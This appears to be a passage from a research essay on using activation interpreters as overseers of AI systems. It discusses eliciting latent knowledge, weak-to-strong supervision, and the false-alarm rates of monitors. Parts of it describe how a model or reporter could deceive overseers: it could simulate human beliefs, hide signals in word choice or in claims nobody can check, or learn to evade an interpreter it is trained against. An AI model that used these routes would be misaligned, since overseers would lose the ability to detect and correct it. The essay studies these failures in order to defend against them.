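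Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass activations through the same layers repeatedly so that the model can do more of its reasoning before it writes anything. Several safety experts told the magazine they worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the design so far that nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all. One of them, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, called for an industry standard.

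If a model reasons in repeated passes through a loop, its activations might be the only record of that reasoning. This would make interpreters more valuable, but perhaps also harder to build. The diffusion oracles lost accuracy on steps far from the one they had trained on, and an interpreter trained on one pass through a loop may lose accuracy on other passes in the same way.

### From activations to oversight

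The argument for using interpreters as overseers has four parts.

1. People cannot judge a system's outputs well enough to catch the dangerous ones.
2. The system's activations contain what it represents about its situation and its actions, including things that its outputs leave out.
3. An interpreter can put this into words accurately.
4. People can check the words and act on them.

The claim about outputs is mostly a forecast, but the argument doesn't depend on all of it. Even where experts could judge each output given enough time, nobody can read everything a widely used system produces.

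There is fairly good evidence that activations contain more information than outputs do, at least about simple facts. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites experiments on "quirky" language models in which linear probes recovered correct answers from activations when the models' outputs were wrong. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites a method that finds directions related to truth without any labels, and concludes that relevant knowledge is often present before outputs express it reliably. It is less clear that this extends to complicated plans. A plan that develops over thousands of tokens may not be present in any one activation, and it may involve concepts that people have no words for.

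People can sometimes check descriptions of work they can't follow. A reviewer who could never check a million lines of code could still understand the claim "this function sends the user's passwords to an outside server", find the function and test it. The reviewer only has to check one claim instead of searching the whole program. This works much less well for claims about motives, which auditors of current models already find the hardest to test.

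We think the weakest part of the argument is the assumption that the interpreter will be accurate, because people can supply correct answers only for cases they understand.

### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Burns and colleagues studied a similar problem by using a weak model in place of the human supervisor. They trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, with some mistakes. Then they fine-tuned a much stronger model on these imperfect labels. For comparison, they also trained the strong model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling. Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

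$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{strong model with weak labels} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model with correct labels} - \text{weak model}}$$

If the weak model is right 60% of the time, the strong model trained on its labels 75%, and the ceiling is 90%, the PGR is 15/30 = 0.5. A PGR of 0 would mean the strong model did no better than its supervisor.

When a model at roughly the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap. Adding a term to the loss that encouraged confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. No method worked well in every setting, and results were poor on reward modelling, where a model learns to predict which chatbot answers people prefer. That is discouraging because reward models are central to how developers align chatbots.

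Burns and colleagues reason that a strong model already represents much of what the task requires, so the labels only have to point it to the right concept. Activation Oracles would depend on something similar if overseers used them on states that people can't label. The experiments give some reason to think this can work, but the researchers list two ways their set-up may be too easy. GPT-4 was trained on a lot of text by people who could do these tasks well, whereas nobody will have written down superhuman knowledge. Its training also gave it little reason to represent a small model's particular mistakes. Future systems will probably represent human judgement in detail, which makes it easier for training to teach them to imitate their supervisors.

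A theoretical analysis, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), finds that the main limits come from the weak supervisor and the training objective. It also warns against training the strong model for too long, which can make the model overfit to the weak labels. If this carries over to interpreters, a larger interpreter would not make up for bad labels.

### A reporter that says what people would believe

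An older problem, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), concerns the danger of imitation. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates it with an imaginary vault in which an AI system operates the machinery that protects a diamond. The system uses a predictor to forecast what the security camera will show after a given series of actions, then chooses the actions whose predicted video looks best to people. Some series of actions are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one might let a thief take the diamond after putting a screen in front of the camera that shows the diamond still in place. The predicted video would look perfect, but the predictor must represent the screen somewhere, or it could not have forecast the video correctly.

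The natural remedy is to train a "reporter" that takes the predictor's internal states and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People provide the training answers in simple cases where they are sure what happened. An activation interpreter is such a reporter.

Training could produce either of two reporters. A direct translator puts into words what the predictor represents about the diamond. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video and reports that instead.

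| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator | A person's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in view of the camera | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a false image | No | Yes | Yes, wrongly |

If people label only cases they are sure about and make no mistakes, the training data contains only cases like those in the first two rows. Both reporters then have the same loss, so the data doesn't favour the honest one. If a case like the one in the last row is included with the wrong label, training favours the human simulator.

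Text inversion in current oracles is a mild form of the same failure, with the interpreter's own conclusions in place of a person's.

Christiano and colleagues do not formally define what a model "knows". They consider only clear cases, in which the predictor correctly forecasts the visible effects of an event but the reporter's answer is that the event did not happen. Their questions are about plain facts, such as where the diamond is, not about what the AI system is trying to do.

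### Replies to the problem

Christiano and colleagues treat their research as a game. One player proposes a way to train the reporter, and another looks for any conceivable situation in which it would fail. A single such situation, however unlikely, defeats the proposal. The failures they describe therefore show that none of these methods is guaranteed to work, though the methods might still work in practice.

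One proposal is to get labels from someone who knows more than the observers. A trusted person could operate the vault, plan a theft that would fool anyone watching, and label it correctly. A reporter that imitated an ordinary observer would then get the answer wrong, and training would correct it. Auditing games with planted secrets could similarly supply labels for interpreters. But training could produce a reporter that simulates a cleverer observer, one who checks for every trick people know. That reporter would still miss a theft that relied on physics nobody has discovered.

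Another proposal compares answers across similar cases. Suppose two thefts are nearly identical, but in one a corner of the false screen shows on camera. A human simulator would report only the theft that people could see, and the difference between its answers would expose it. However, a reporter might learn to keep its answers consistent under whatever checks people can apply. Christiano and colleagues admit that this objection is far from conclusive, and we think such paired cases would be a useful test for any interpreter.

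Training without human answers removes the direct incentive to imitate people. *ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center's report on a contest it ran, describes many of the 197 entries as proposing a similar approach, which would reward a reporter if its answers helped another AI with some task, most commonly guessing the predictor's activations. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) put much the same idea into practice, with the reconstructor as the other AI.

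The organisers' first objection was that the reporter could hide information in its choice of words. Anthropic's paraphrasing and translation tests found little sign of such codes. Those tests would not rule out a harder objection, that the reporter could hide information in claims nobody can check, such as claims about what is happening on the far side of the moon. If a theft leaves no visible trace, "the camera has been tampered with" is also such a claim, and the reporter could use it as a signal for something else. The Alignment Research Center considered this a substantial extra assumption and gave prizes to proposals that failed only because of this objection. In an NLA, claims about what the target is thinking are the most exposed to it.

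The warm start in NLAs also reintroduces some human-style guessing, because it uses summaries written by Claude that are close to what a human simulator would produce. Later training has to move the verbalizer away from these summaries.

Another entry proposed making the smallest change to the predictor's state that flips one of the reporter's answers, then running the rest of the computation and checking how the reporter's other answers change. In a related test of the diffusion oracle, changing the generator until the oracle gave a new answer usually changed the picture to match. That test is harder to apply to a well-hidden theft, because the visible result is the same whether or not anything was stolen.

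*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* uses no interpreter. It trains a model to respond to evaluators of varying quality. In deployment, the model is asked to behave as it would for an ideal evaluator. This depends on the model extrapolating correctly beyond the best evaluator used in training.

In 2021 Christiano put the chance of a solution that works even in the worst case at about 50%. A solution may also be unnecessary, because ordinary training on easy questions might produce honest answers to hard ones, or somewhat weaker AI systems might help align their successors before the problem becomes severe. Experiments on current interpreters give mixed evidence about which kind of reporter training produces. The oracles that named secret words absent from the prompt were not simulating a person who had read it, but the many cases of text inversion are evidence that training produces reporters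 that do simulate such a person.

### How large should the interpreter be?

Puglisi and colleagues found it intuitive that a system overseeing a powerful AI should at least match its computational complexity. A very small interpreter probably couldn't describe everything in a large target. But it doesn't have to repeat the target's computation, because it starts from the results of that computation. To report that a diamond is missing, it only needs to find where the target represents the diamond and recognise what that state means.

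Extra capacity also has a drawback, because a larger interpreter is better able to simulate people. Christiano and colleagues considered penalising complexity, reasoning that a dictionary from the predictor's concepts to human ones should be simpler than a full model of human reasoning. This may hold for a small predictor. As the predictor grows, the dictionary may have to grow with it, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. In the worst case, honest translation therefore becomes the more complicated solution for the most capable systems.

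Access to the target currently seems to matter more than size. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* trained two larger outside models on the same questions as its observer, which shares the target's weights. Their average AUROCs were 0.684 and 0.647, far below the observer's 0.907. The outside models received only the text, so the experiment didn't test how a larger interpreter would do with the activations.

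Matching the target's size may be feasible, because researchers usually build an Activation Oracle by adding a small adapter to the target model itself. The same paper cites August 2026 work by Choi and colleagues on scaling these oracles to trillion-parameter models.

*Scalable End to End Interpretability* argues for training superhuman interpretability assistants instead of superhuman general-purpose AI. To keep these assistants useful to people, it suggests having them make claims that people can test, or rewarding them for how well people answer questions with their help, with a language model standing in for the people. We think testable claims are more promising, because the reward still needs questions with known answers. Where no answer is known, it could again favour explanations that are merely convincing.

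### Can a copy report on its original?

A copy of the target is usually its most accurate interpreter, but it may also inherit the target's faults. If the target has learned never to mention a certain fact, an interpreter that starts from the same weights may also omit it, and the interpreter's training will correct this only if the questions cover that fact. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* reports concept-specific blind spots, which show that something like this can happen.

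*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* raises the possibility that a misaligned assistant could compromise its observer. The paper found influence in the other direction. After observer training, asking the assistant follow-up questions revealed its behaviour much better, with AUROC rising from 0.776 to 0.892, and Activation Oracles also did better on the assistant. This side effect is welcome, but it means the two roles are not independent. The paper did not test the observer on models fine-tuned to have hidden objectives, which would be the most relevant cases.

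If overseers suspect that a fault came from later training, they can build the interpreter from an earlier version of the target. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* does this by using a copy of the base model as its oracle. If they suspect that the fault dates from the original training, they could add an interpreter from another model family and investigate any disagreement between the two.

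### Training a target against its interpreter

If an interpreter reports that a model intends to deceive its user, developers may be tempted to penalise the model for it during training. The penalty would fall by the same amount whether the model stopped planning to deceive or began to represent the same plan in a form that the interpreter describes as harmless. Training favours whichever change is easier to find, and an interpreter with known errors leaves many ways to make the second.

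The blogger thezvi made a general version of this objection to the 2023 plan in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, arguing that punishing an effective behaviour whenever someone detects it leads to deception. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* recommends against training the assistant on the observer's reports, because the assistant could learn to evade the observer. Updating the interpreter as the target changes would help only if its new training data revealed the disguised plan, and labels based on what people can see might not reveal it.

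The same thing can happen without an explicit penalty. If developers keep adjusting a model's training until the alarms stop, they are selecting for models that don't set off alarms. Using an alarm to look for a cause is safer, as Anthropic did when descriptions that mentioned Russian led it to faulty training examples. Developers can then fix the cause and check the new model with an interpreter that played no part in the decision.

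### False alarms in a million transcripts

Even an accurate interpreter would raise mostly false alarms if serious misconduct is rare. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 1 transcript in 10,000 is bad, and that a monitor built on an interpreter flags 90% of bad transcripts and 1% of harmless ones. In a million transcripts, the numbers would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
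| Bad | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

The chance that a flagged transcript is bad is

$$P(\text{bad} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{90}{10{,}089} \approx 0.9\%$$

More than 99 alarms in 100 would be false. The monitor would still help reviewers decide what to read, since about one in 112 flagged transcripts would be bad, compared with one in 10,000 picked at random. At ten minutes each, reading all the flagged transcripts would take about 1,700 hours, which a large company could manage. But a single alarm would not justify shutting a system down or accusing it of deception.

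A second check with the same error rates would leave 81 bad transcripts and about 100 harmless ones flagged, so nearly half of the remaining alarms would be real. This assumes that the two checks make independent mistakes, so asking the same interpreter again would not be enough. Testing the claim by a different method, such as an intervention or a search of the training data, would come closer to independence.

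For half the alarms to be real after a single check, the monitor could flag at most about 1 in 11,000 harmless transcripts. Current tests are far too small to establish such a rate. The observer's largest test set has 1,500 examples. Even if all of them were harmless and the monitor flagged none, the true rate could still be as high as 0.2%, or 2,000 false alarms per million harmless transcripts. AUROC doesn't establish the rate either, because it averages over strict and lenient thresholds, and a monitor would have to run at a very strict one.

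The 90% detection rate in the example is also optimistic for a system more capable than its overseers. Researchers would have to estimate it from misconduct they had planted or already understood, and the transcripts they most need to catch may look quite different.
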